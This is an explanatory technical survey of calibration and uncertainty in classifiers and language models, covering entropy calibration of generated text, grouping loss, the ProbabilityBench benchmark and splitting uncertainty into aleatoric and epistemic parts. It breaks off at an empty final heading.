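A language model is a classifier whose labels are tokens. It predicts a distribution for the next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text. Entropy calibration compares two averages of minus the logarithm of this probability, both divided by the number of tokens:

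- the entropy, averaged over texts that the model generates
- the log loss, averaged over texts that people wrote

A language model is entropy calibrated if the average entropy of its next-token predictions on text it generates equals its average log loss on human text. For an ordinary classifier, both averages are taken over the same inputs. Here the inputs differ because the model predicts each token from the text so far, and when computing the entropy, that text is the model's own, including any mistakes. So good next-token predictions on human text do not ensure that the two averages agree.

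Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, measured the gap in four models of the time. They converted both averages into effective numbers of next words (e raised to the value in nats):

| Model and training text | From log loss on human text | From entropy of generated text |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| CNN-LSTM, Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
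| Transformer, Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2, WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

For GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, the difference between the entropy and the log loss was 0.95 nats per token. The entropy started close to the log loss and rose as the generated text grew longer.

### Why the gap can grow with length

Braverman and colleagues also proved a limit on the gap. Let n be the number of tokens in a text, M the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and ε the average KL divergence per token between human text and the model. Then, after a slight adjustment that keeps any text from having a probability near zero,

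|log loss − entropy| ≤ √(2ε(n + 1)) × (log M + log(1/ε)/n)

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality: if a quantity never exceeds B in absolute value, its averages under two distributions differ by at most B√(2 KL). Here the quantity is the negative log probability of a whole text. The KL divergence is about nε for a text of length n, so length appears under the square root.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a very accurate model (ε = 0.001 nats), the theorem's limit is 4.9 nats per token for texts of 100 tokens. For texts of 1,000 tokens it is 15.3, which is more than the largest possible entropy, 10.8, so the theorem guarantees nothing for texts that long or longer.

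Braverman and colleagues show that the upper limit isn't loose just because of the proof, by giving an example in which the entropy comes within a constant factor of its maximum. Their model writes texts of n words exactly as people do, except that at each word it has a 1 in n chance of switching permanently to random words. With n = 1,000, its log loss on human text is only about 0.001 nats per word above the minimum, because human text never makes that switch. But 63% of the texts the model generates have switched by the end, and 37% of all its words are random. If human text has an entropy of 3 nats per word, the model's text has about 5.9.

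### What larger models change

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, asked whether the problem disappears as models grow. They tested four families of open models, from 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. For each dataset they took 5,000 examples, gave the model the first 128 tokens of each (after the writing prompt or programming problem, if there was one), and let it continue for up to 1,024. The log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end, while the entropy on the models' own text kept rising.

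The gap shrank slowly as models grew. For the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, it was roughly proportional to parameter count to the power −0.13 on the two kinds of prose and −0.35 on code. A model ten times as large would have a gap about 26% smaller on prose and 55% smaller on code. For the older families, the gap on prose barely changed with size (the exponent was about zero).

Cao and colleagues offer an explanation based on rare words. Suppose that the k-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/k^α, and that a model becomes incoherent whenever it generates a token that appeared only once in training. With m training tokens, the chance of generating such a token is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). Code has an α of about 1.5, so a thousand times as much data makes the chance ten times smaller. For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely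 reduces the chance, because it keeps adding words that appear only once. The predicted exponents are close to the measured ones, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are few for testing such a theory. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so applying the exponents to the much more capable models of 2026 is an extrapolation.

The same experiments suggest why people who use chatbots rarely see the text become incoherent. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, lowered the entropy, which became too low in the largest models. It also raised the log loss on human text. Lowering the temperature of each next-token prediction likewise reduced the entropy and raised the log loss.

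### Calibrating text without losing accuracy

With an ordinary classifier, the temperature that matches entropy to loss also minimizes loss, so there is no such trade-off. A base model probably differs because its excess entropy arises in the odd contexts created by its own output. Training minimizes next-token loss on human text, so a temperature of 1 is already close to the best there, and entropy and loss roughly agree. A temperature low enough to remove the excess entropy is too low for human text.

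Applying one temperature to the probabilities of whole texts would avoid the trade-off. Each text then counts as a single label, and the earlier argument about slopes applies unchanged. Braverman and colleagues proved that the best such temperature makes entropy equal log loss without raising the log loss. However, rescaling the probabilities means summing over every possible text, and there are about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. Cao and colleagues proved that a smaller computation is enough if a method can accurately predict the entropy that will follow each possible next token. Their procedure adjusts each token's probability according to that prediction. It needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, so they present it only as evidence that the trade-off is avoidable.

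*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) applies a similar idea in a method called EPIC, which estimates entropy a few tokens ahead and only for the candidates that could still be chosen. In tests, the entropy of EPIC's text followed the log loss much more closely than it did with the usual methods, which exclude improbable tokens. A language model judge chose EPIC's stories over those of one such method 58% of the time, compared with 54% for the best alternative. On school mathematics problems, EPIC got 85.4% right, while always choosing the most probable token got 79.3%. These percentages fit a sample of only 82 problems, which would make the lead five problems. The evidence is therefore stronger that EPIC improves calibration than that it improves reasoning.

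Raising the per-token temperature never lowers the entropy of a single prediction, but Mattei and Loureiro show that it can lower the entropy of a text. In their example, a text has two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. The second is nearly a coin toss after a 1 and almost certain after a 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the first token is 1 about 60% of the time, and the text's entropy is 1.077 nats. At 0.5, the first token is 1 only 52% of the time, so the uncertain continuation is less common and the entropy falls to 1.053 nats. The effect is small, and whether it matters in real language models is an open question. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy per word of generated text showed no dependence on temperature and was lower than in a corpus of American English, but it warns that its samples may be too small for reliable estimates.

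### From entropy to a stated probability of error

For questions with a right answer, users mostly want to know how likely the answer is to be wrong. The entropy of several sampled answers can rank questions from safer to riskier, but 1.3 bits is not a probability of error. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained a model to state such a probability, in three steps:

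1. They sampled several answers to each question, represented each answer as a list of numbers, and computed an entropy from the similarities between them. The formula is Shannon's, applied to the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix. If ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one, with complete similarity inside groups and none between them, the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The result is then the same as the semantic entropy.
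2. They converted the entropy into a probability of error with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. The curve was fitted to held-out questions for which another model had judged the answers right or wrong.
3. They used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason about its answer and state a probability of error close to the one from step 2. The reward was 1 minus the difference between the two, and differences below 0.05 counted as 0.05.

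After training, the model needs no repeated sampling. Jenane and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, trained it on general-knowledge questions and also tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE), for which lower is better, and AUROC, for which higher is better:

| Method | ECE, general knowledge | AUROC, general knowledge | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
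|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.0% | 51.9% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Original model, reasoning first | 34.2% | 66.2% | 22.3% | 62.2% |
| Trained with a Brier-score reward | 15.7% | 83.4% | 33.3% | 66.9% |
| Trained with the entropy-based reward | 7.2% | 81.5% | 3.2% | 66.7% |

The entropy-based reward produced much better calibration than the Brier-score reward, which compares the stated probability directly with whether the answer was wrong. It was no better at telling wrong answers from right ones. The gain is therefore in the scale of the stated probabilities, which came from step 2, where the method uses information about which answers were correct. The experiment did not test the simpler alternative of applying Platt scaling to the original model's stated probabilities, so it can't show how much of the improvement required entropy or reinforcement learning. The result on mathematics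 is impressive for a model trained on other questions, but a low ECE and an AUROC of 67% mean that the stated probabilities are about right on average and only moderately useful for deciding which answers to check.

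## Calibrated predictions that hide differences between inputs

Predicted probabilities can be right on average but still poorly indicate which answers are wrong, because inputs with the same prediction can have true class probabilities q(x) well above or below the group's average.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two equally common inputs and two labels. The true probability of the first label is 0.9 for one input and 0.1 for the other, but the model predicts 0.5 for both. Across both inputs, the first label occurs half the time, so the model is fully calibrated. Its prediction has an entropy of 0.693 nats for each input, while the true distributions, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each have an entropy of 0.325 nats. The difference of 0.368 nats is information about the label that is in the input but not in the prediction.

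*Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical example. A calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to each patient in a group, and 60% of them have cancer. But the rate could be 100% in one half of the group and 20% in the other. The reported entropy of 0.67 nats would then be too high for both halves, whose true entropies are 0 and 0.50 nats.

### The three parts of log loss

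Among inputs that receive the same prediction p, the average log loss is KL(c‖p) + H(c), where c stands for the observed frequencies. The second term has two parts of its own. To find them, suppose that someone replaces p with c for the whole group. For an input with true probabilities q, the expected log loss is then

−Σ q_k log c_k = H(q) + KL(q‖c)

Now average both sides over the group. The average of q_k is c_k, so the left side becomes −Σ c_k log c_k, which is H(c). Averaging over all the groups as well, and writing E for an average over inputs, gives

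expected log loss = E[KL(c‖p)] + E[KL(q‖c)] + E[H(q)]

The first term is miscalibration. The second is the grouping loss, which comes from giving the same prediction to inputs whose true class probabilities differ. It is I(Y; X | p), the mutual information between the label Y and the input X given the prediction p. It measures how much the input would reduce uncertainty about the label for someone who already knows the prediction. The third term, H(Y | X), is the entropy that remains even for someone who knows q(x).

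The next table applies the formula to four models of the two-input example, in nats:

| Reported for the two inputs | Miscalibration | Grouping loss | Remaining entropy | Expected log loss | Reported entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.087 | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.780 | 0.611 |
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.084 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.409 | 0.098 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

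The model that reports 0.98 and 0.02 is overconfident, but it has a much lower log loss than the calibrated model that always reports 0.5, because it distinguishes the two inputs.

### Why calibrated entropy is too high on average

Entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average of distributions is at least the average of their entropies. Within a group, c is the average of the true distributions q, and full calibration means p = c. A fully calibrated model's average entropy is therefore never below the average true entropy, and the excess equals the grouping loss. A model whose average entropy is lower than the average true entropy, as with 0.98 and 0.02 in the table, must be miscalibrated.

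Calibrated probabilities match the label frequencies only on average over the inputs that receive the same prediction. Suppose a model gives one prediction to a group of inputs, of which 60% certainly have the first of two labels and the other 40% are equally likely to have either label. The calibrated prediction is (0.8, 0.2), with an entropy of 0.50 nats. That is too high for the certain inputs, whose true entropy is 0, and too low for the rest, whose true entropy is 0.69 nats.

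The same argument applies to estimates of how hard a task is. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) studies the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. With two labels, it is the average across inputs of the smaller of the two true probabilities. Because the smaller probability is also a concave function, using calibrated probabilities in place of the true ones can make the estimate much too high. In the two-input example, it would be 50% instead of 10%. Ushio and colleagues proved that isotonic regression gives a reliable estimate with enough data, provided that the original probabilities rank the inputs correctly. A model that always reports 0.5 does not meet this condition.

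### What recalibration leaves behind

Recalibration can at best replace p with c, which removes miscalibration but not grouping loss. It can change predictions of 0.98 and 0.02 for two inputs to 0.9 and 0.1, but if both predictions are 0.7, it can only change them to the same value, such as 0.5. Temperature scaling leaves the grouping loss unchanged because it keeps different predictions different. Histogram binning can increase it by merging different predictions.

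Charpentier and Fernandes Machado confirmed this in a simulation with two input features and known true probabilities. Recalibrating a logistic model that used one feature removed almost all of its miscalibration but barely changed its grouping loss. A model that used both features had a much lower grouping loss. Reducing the scores to a few distinct values increased the grouping loss.

Combining models can also recover lost information, though it may spoil their calibration. Another of their examples has four equally common inputs:

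| True probability | First model | Second model | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Each model is calibrated, but the average of their predictions is not, because the label never occurs when the average is 0.25 and always occurs when it is 0.75. Inputs with the same average do have the same true probability, so the grouping loss is zero. The average has an expected log loss of 0.49 nats, compared with 0.56 for either model alone. Recalibrating it would lower the loss to 0.35 nats, the average true entropy.

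With limited training data, reducing the grouping loss can increase miscalibration. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025) illustrate this in *Random Forest Calibration* with decision trees, which sort inputs into groups and predict each group's label proportions in the training data. In their small example, a tree with a single group had no miscalibration and a grouping loss of 0.15, as measured by the Brier score. One split cut the grouping loss to 0.025 and raised miscalibration to only 0.005. Splitting further, until every group contained training examples of only one label, raised miscalibration to 0.29, because the tree then predicted only probabilities of 0 and 1.

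Neural networks have a related problem during training. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that miscalibration and the rest of the loss reach their minimums at different times, so stopping when the total loss is lowest is a compromise. They recommend stopping when the loss after temperature scaling is lowest and then recalibrating, which lowered test loss across several types of model and data.

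### Measuring grouping loss in real models

Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, credits Kull and Flach with the term "grouping loss" and notes that Murphy and Winkler had already recognized the problem in 1977. Although q(x) is unknown for real data, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a way to estimate a lower limit in 2022:

1. Sort the test inputs into bins by confidence, and divide the inputs into two halves.
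2. On the first half, fit a decision tree that splits each bin into regions. The tree uses the values in the network's second-to-last layer, which describe the input in more detail than the prediction does.
3. On the second half, calculate the fraction of correct predictions in each region.
4. In each bin, average the squared differences between the regions' fractions and the fraction for the whole bin, weighting each region by its size.
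5. Subtract the amounts that chance variation and the width of the bins would produce on their own.

If a bin consists of two equal regions where 60% and 80% of predictions are correct, step 4 gives 0.1² = 0.01. The final estimate is a lower limit because true probabilities can also vary within a region. Step 5 is necessary because a wide bin mixes inputs to which the network gave different confidences, which inflates the measured grouping loss. By contrast, wide bins tend to hide miscalibration.

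Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 image networks trained on ImageNet. On a test set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other unusual depictions of ImageNet objects, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not reduce it. One network, ConvNeXt, had more grouping loss than miscalibration. The networks showed little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. BART, a language model used to classify whether a question belonged to a given topic, also showed grouping loss on five topics that were new to it, but not on the five it was trained on.

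This suggests that hidden differences are mainly a problem when inputs are unlike the training data. However, the image networks are now old, and the experiment grouped images by confidence alone, so some of the differences may have been visible in the probabilities of the other classes.

In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) made the first such measurements on language models that generate answers. They asked small models of the time about people's birth years, the founders of companies and the composers of songs. One method derived a model's confidence from how well its repeated answers agreed. For birth years, Mistral-7B's confidences were close to calibrated overall, but while they were satisfactory for American and French people, they were badly wrong for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The estimated grouping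 loss was only 0.002 on the Brier scale, compared with 0.013 for miscalibration, so a small average can hide large errors for particular groups.

The harm also depends on the decision. Suppose someone acts whenever the probability exceeds 0.5, and a calibrated model reports 0.75 for two equally common inputs whose true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. Knowing the true probabilities would not change either decision. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, it would raise the share of correct decisions from 50% to 90%. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves upper and lower bounds on this harm for problems with two labels, and shows that grouping loss matters most when the calibrated probability is close to the decision threshold.

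The theory was tested with six pre-trained models on 14 datasets for detecting hate speech. The estimated harm from grouping loss accounted for about half of the variation in how much further training improved decisions beyond recalibration. Calibration errors and the Brier score accounted for at most a tenth. Isotonic regression, the simplest recalibration method tested, improved decisions more than the elaborate ones. If a recalibrated model still leads to poor decisions, better features or more training are more promising than another recalibration method.

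### Exact probabilities in ProbabilityBench

*ProbabilityBench*, published in October 2026, uses artificial worlds in which q(x) is known, so lower limits are unnecessary. Dai and colleagues built a world of peer review and one of credit risk, in addition to the audit for leaked secrets. Each world starts with random facts whose probabilities are known, and a fixed rule determines the label from those facts. A short memo describes some of the facts and omits the others. To find q(x), Dai and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the combinations of facts that would produce the same memo, then calculate what share of that total leads to each label.

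In the peer review world, a paper has eight qualities, such as novelty and technical validity, each rated 0, 1 or 2. The acceptance rule weights the ratings by paper type, adds a bonus for certain combinations, and then adds a random adjustment that does not appear in any memo. The adjustment is zero 72% of the time and otherwise lies between −5 and 5. A paper is accepted if its total is at least 11.5 and it has no serious flaw.

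One memo describes a theoretical paper with sound arguments and strong evidence but little novelty. The paper's total before the adjustment is 12.0, so it fails only if the adjustment is −1 or lower, and the probability of acceptance is 0.86. If the memo left out novelty, a reader would have to allow for the paper being more original, and the same rules would give 0.93. Each probability is correct given the information in that version of the memo.

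In the credit risk world, a company similarly defaults if its resources, plus a hidden adjustment, fall short of its obligations. Each world has three versions that hide progressively more. In peer review, the lowest achievable error rate rises from 3.4% to 9.1% and then to 10.9%.

Turning facts into text could change the probabilities if the wording omitted a fact or revealed extra information about the label. Dai and colleagues prevent this by using a fixed phrase for each value of a categorical fact and a fixed template for each number. A reader can recover every visible fact from the memo, and nothing else in it bears on the label. Each memo also contains eight irrelevant details, such as the month of submission.

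Dai and colleagues tested 16 models on the middle version of each world. Eight were decision models, which return a probability directly, and eight were generative models, which wrote the probability as text. Each model saw 25 labeled memos and then judged 300 new cases per world. They ran the experiment three times with different data. The score was the average KL divergence from the exact probabilities, which is the sum of miscalibration and grouping loss. They limited the reported probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 so that a single wrong prediction made with certainty could not make the average infinite.

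OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest divergence in the peer review world, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two. Perplexity Decider, a decision model, was the cheapest in all three, at one hundredth of GPT-5.6 Terra's and Claude Sonnet 5.5's price per input token. In 14 cases, no other model was both cheaper and better, and ten of those were decision models. Most of the 16 models were inexpensive, so the ranking is weak evidence about the most capable ones.

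More labelled examples did not always help. In a separate test with up to 50 examples, Jev's divergence in peer review fell while GPT-5.6 Luna's doubled. Both models improved in credit risk, Jev more than Luna. In the audit world, Jev barely changed, and Luna did best with no examples. Luna's results also varied widely between runs.

A useful benchmark for these scores is a model that ignores the memo and always reports the base rate, the overall frequency of the label. It is calibrated, so its entire KL divergence is grouping loss. That equals the entropy of the base rate minus the average true entropy, and both follow from the published figures for the middle versions:

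| World | Base rate | Entropy of the base rate (nats) | Average true entropy (nats) | KL divergence of the base rate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 0.241 | 0.552 | 0.194 | 0.358 |
| Leaked secrets | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.220 | 0.473 |
| Credit risk | 0.211 | 0.515 | 0.211 | 0.304 |

In peer review, Jev's divergence with 50 examples was 0.203 nats, 43% below the 0.358 nats from predicting the acceptance rate for every memo. Luna's was 0.411 nats, so it would have done better to ignore the memos and report that rate. Estimating the rate from the 50 examples would have added only about 0.01 nats to the 0.358.

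A coding agent made the opposite mistake in a program it wrote for the audit world. The agent had 50 labelled memos that stated the secret letter exactly, and worked out which position in the file identifier to check. Its program reported a probability of 1 if the letter there matched the secret and 0 otherwise. No classifier could have a higher expected accuracy on these memos. But some matches happen by chance, so the true probability after a match is 0.963 and the program's expected log loss is infinite. All the avoidable loss comes from miscalibration, and replacing 1 with 0.963 would make every probability exact.

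## Chance and lack of knowledge

Someone has tossed one coin thousands of times and found it fair. A second coin is bent, and nobody has tossed it or knows which side the bend favours. For either coin, the best prediction for the next toss is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 1 bit. But further tosses would hardly change the prediction for the fair coin, while ten tosses could greatly change the prediction for the bent one.

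Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice) is the uncertainty about the label that would remain if we knew the true class probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about those probabilities. The fair coin has only aleatoric uncertainty, while the bent coin has both kinds, since even someone who knew that it lands heads 80% of the time would be unsure about the next toss.

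The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what counts as the input. If a camera measured the speed and spin of a fair coin as it left the hand, a physicist could predict the toss better than chance, and some of the aleatoric uncertainty would disappear. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists an input that explains too little about the label as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. This uncertainty can be reduced by measuring more about each input, but not by adding training examples.

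### Second-order distributions and the standard split

A second-order distribution, meaning a distribution over possible predictive distributions, can represent the difference between the coins, which a single predictive distribution cannot. For the fair coin, it puts all its weight on (0.5, 0.5). For the bent coin, one option is to spread the weight evenly over every probability of heads from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) for heads on the next toss after s heads in n tosses, so one head in one toss raises it from 1/2 to 2/3, and ten heads in ten tosses raise it to 11/12.

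Exact Bayesian calculations are infeasible for large neural networks. Engineers often train an ensemble instead, usually five to ten networks with different random starting points, and treat the networks' predictions as a sample from a second-order distribution. Let p_m be the prediction of member m and p̄ the average of all the predictions. The standard split is

H(p̄) = average of H(p_m) + average of KL(p_m‖p̄)

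The derivation is the same as for the grouping loss, with ensemble members in place of inputs. The last term is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. Most authors treat it as the epistemic part of the uncertainty and the average entropy as the aleatoric part.

Two ensembles with the same average prediction show the effect, in bits:

| Members' probabilities of heads | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
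|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Hofman and colleagues explain mutual information as the amount by which the expected log loss would fall if someone revealed which ensemble member was right. For the divided ensemble, the loss would fall from 1 bit to 0.47 bits.

### Objections to the split

Wimmer and colleagues listed properties that measures of uncertainty should have and tested the split against them. For two labels, with the weight spread over probabilities of heads, the results are:

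| Property | Does the split have it? |
|---|---|
| No part is ever negative | Yes |
| Epistemic uncertainty is zero when all the weight is on one distribution | Yes |
| Total and epistemic uncertainty are highest when the weight is spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Total: yes. Epistemic: no |
| Spreading the weight out around the same average raises total and epistemic uncertainty | Total: no. Epistemic: yes |
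| Shifting the weight towards 0.5 raises total and aleatoric uncertainty | Total: yes. Aleatoric: usually |
| Shifting the weight without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty the same | No |

If the bent coin's chance of heads is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the total entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.72 bits are average entropy and 0.28 bits are mutual information. If the coin instead has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, the mutual information is 1 bit. A person who has narrowed the coin down to two possibilities surely knows more than one who has excluded nothing, but this measure gives them the higher epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

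The paper is partly mistaken about spreading. When the weight spreads out around a fixed average, H(p̄) stays the same and the average entropy falls because entropy is concave, so mutual information must rise. The paper includes a proposition that mutual information can fail to rise, but its example changes the average from 0.7 to 0.5 and so does not test the property. The objection does apply to total uncertainty, which depends only on the average.

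The requirement that a measure always rise with spreading also conflicts with the requirement that it be highest for an even spread. Suppose we start with the even spread and replace each probability of heads θ with certain heads (with probability θ) or certain tails (otherwise). The average is still 0.5, but half the weight is now on 0 and half on 1, which is as spread out as possible. Any measure that always rises with spreading must therefore be higher for a coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed than for a coin about which nothing is known. Mutual information meets the spreading requirement, so it cannot meet the other.

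Shifting an even spread for the probability of heads from 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.85 raises the mutual information from 0.039 to 0.043 bits. (The paper gives 0.08 for the shifted spread, which does not match the formula.) The mutual information rises because log loss penalizes an error of a given size more heavily near 0 or 1. Under the Brier score, the corresponding quantity is twice the variance of the probability of heads, which is the same for both spreads.

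A more damaging criticism, which does not depend on any list of properties, is that the average entropy is weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the bent coin's possible biases, the average is 0.72 bits, but the coin's true entropy could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, so the average is neither an upper nor a lower limit. Requiring total uncertainty to equal the sum of its aleatoric and epistemic parts also causes a problem. Before the first toss, an ideal measure would put total and epistemic uncertainty at the same maximum, which leaves nothing for the aleatoric part even if the coin later proves to be fair.

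Wimmer and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits and small photographs, training on between 1% and 100% of the available images. The true aleatoric uncertainty of the test images does not depend on the size of the training set, but in three of the four combinations of method and dataset, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell as the training set grew. Part of the uncertainty classified as chance was therefore due to a lack of data.

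### Whether a distribution can express ignorance

Some critics reject second-order distributions altogether. If a mint produces coins of every bias equally often, someone who picks one of its coins at random knows that the second-order distribution is uniform. Someone with a bent coin of unknown origin may use the same uniform distribution for lack of a better one. The two people are in different states of knowledge, but every measure computed from the distribution has the same value for both.

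Hofman and colleagues add that whether a distribution is uniform depends on the choice of scale. If a coin's probability of heads is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the chance of two heads in a row is below 0.25 with probability 0.5. If the chance of two heads is uniformly distributed instead, it is below 0.25 with probability 0.25. The two quantities can't both be uniformly distributed, although someone who knows nothing about one also knows nothing about the other.

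Their alternative is a credal set, which contains all distributions that remain possible, without weights. Entropy cannot be averaged without weights, so they report its lowest and highest values in the set as the range of aleatoric uncertainty. They measure epistemic uncertainty as the largest divergence between any two distributions in the set. For the bent coin, entropy ranges from 0 to 1 bit, and the largest divergence, measured as squared distance, is 2, the maximum possible.

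The epistemic uncertainty depends on the loss. If someone knows only that the coin favours heads, the probability of heads can be anything above 0.5. Under zero-one loss the epistemic uncertainty is zero, because "heads" is the best guess for every probability in that range. A drawback of credal sets is that one extreme member can determine the result, and Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to split total uncertainty for such sets. A defender of second-order distributions can also reply that the owners of the two coins, if they had to bet, would have no reason to bet differently from each other.

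### Which model predicts, and what stands in for the truth

Schweighofer and colleagues keep second-order distributions but argue that the standard split depends on two unstated choices. They define total uncertainty as the entropy of the predicting model plus its KL divergence from the true distribution. The true distribution is unknown, so a model has to stand in for it. The predicting model can be one chosen network, the ensemble's average, or a network drawn at random for each input. The stand-in can be another single network, the average, or each member in turn. These options give nine measures, and the standard split uses a randomly drawn network as the predicting model and the average as the stand-in.

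For the ensemble divided between 0.9 and 0.1, four of the combinations give these values in bits:

| Predicting model | Stand-in for the truth | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | Average | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| One member | Each member in turn | 0.47 | 1.27 | 1.74 |
| Average | Average | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Average | Each member in turn | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.74 |

Aleatoric uncertainty more than doubles if the user acts on the ensemble's average prediction instead of one member's. Schweighofer and colleagues accept this change because they treat aleatoric uncertainty as a property of the predicting model, not the coin. This answers the objection that the estimate can differ from the true entropy, but only by changing what "aleatoric uncertainty" means.

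Hofman and colleagues generalize the measure differently. They treat one randomly drawn member as the prediction and another as the truth, and measure the divergence between them with any proper loss. Under zero-one loss, two members that assign heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.4. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the epistemic uncertainty is zero because both members make heads the more likely outcome. Their mutual information is still 0.09 bits, but someone who needs only the top label can ignore that disagreement.

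In experiments by Schweighofer and colleagues, the choice of predicting model made a modest difference. When the average of ten image networks made the predictions, accuracy on the predictions kept was at most 89.5% if they were ranked by measures built around a single network, 90.3% with the best measure built around the average, and 90.1% with mutual information.

Active learning is a harder test of the epistemic part. A model repeatedly selects the next examples for people to label, and those with high epistemic uncertainty should be the most instructive. On handwritten digits, mutual information did as well as the entropy of the average prediction. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, mutual information and the other epistemic measures did worse than that entropy. They performed about as well as random selection up to about 1,500 labelled images and slightly worse after that.

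### Higher-order calibration

These measures are computed from a model's outputs, so none is guaranteed to describe the world. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition under which the standard split between chance and lack of knowledge does describe it.

Their example is a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. In one hospital, all the scans for which it predicts 50% are ambiguous, with a true probability of 0.5. In another, half of those scans clearly call for a cast and half clearly do not, but the model cannot tell them apart. The 50% prediction is calibrated in both hospitals. Higher-order calibration also requires that, among the inputs that receive the same second-order distribution, the true class probabilities q(x) have that distribution. The model must therefore put all its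 weight on 0.5 in the first hospital, and half on 0 and half on 1 in the second.

One label per scan is not enough to tell which hospital has the ambiguous scans, because half the labels are "cast" in both. A second independent opinion on each scan reveals the difference, since two doctors disagree half the time on ambiguous scans and never on clear ones.

If higher-order calibration holds, the model's average entropy equals the average of H(q(x)) over the inputs that receive the same prediction, because both are averages of entropy over the same distribution. The mutual information equals the grouping loss within that group. In this setting, epistemic uncertainty means the model's failure to separate inputs with different q(x).

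The guarantee covers the group as a whole, not each input. If half the scans in a group are clear (0 bits) and half are toss-ups (1 bit), the correct aleatoric value is 0.5 bits, although no single scan has that entropy. A correct aleatoric value also does not prove that the prediction is good. When the labels of the inputs are fixed, a model that is certain of the wrong label still gives the correct aleatoric uncertainty of zero.

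The number of labels needed per input depends on which entropy is used. For the Brier score, two are enough, because the fraction of pairs that disagree estimates the average of 1 − Σ q_k². Shannon entropy needs more, and the number grows as the permitted error shrinks. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that estimating the whole second-order distribution from k labels per input leaves an error of at most K/(2√k) for K classes, on a scale whose maximum is 2. For two classes and 100 labels, the bound is 0.1.

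Their method for correcting an existing classifier is simple:

1. Group held-out inputs by the classifier's prediction.
2. Collect k labels for each input and convert them into vote shares.
3. For a new input in a group, report that group's collection of vote shares as the second-order distribution.

The amount of data required grows quickly. With ten classes, two labels can produce 55 different vote counts, but ten labels can produce 92,378.

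Ahdritz and colleagues tested the method on images that Peterson and colleagues had asked many people to label. The estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, which here means disagreement among people, became more accurate with more labels per image, and the gains were clear beyond two labels. The images with the largest epistemic share were mostly unusual views or close crops that people recognized easily, so a better model could get them right. Most of the images with the largest aleatoric share were poor or ambiguous, and annotators disagreed about them. The method cannot help with outcomes that occur only once, such as whether a particular patient recovers.

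### Predicting pairs of labels

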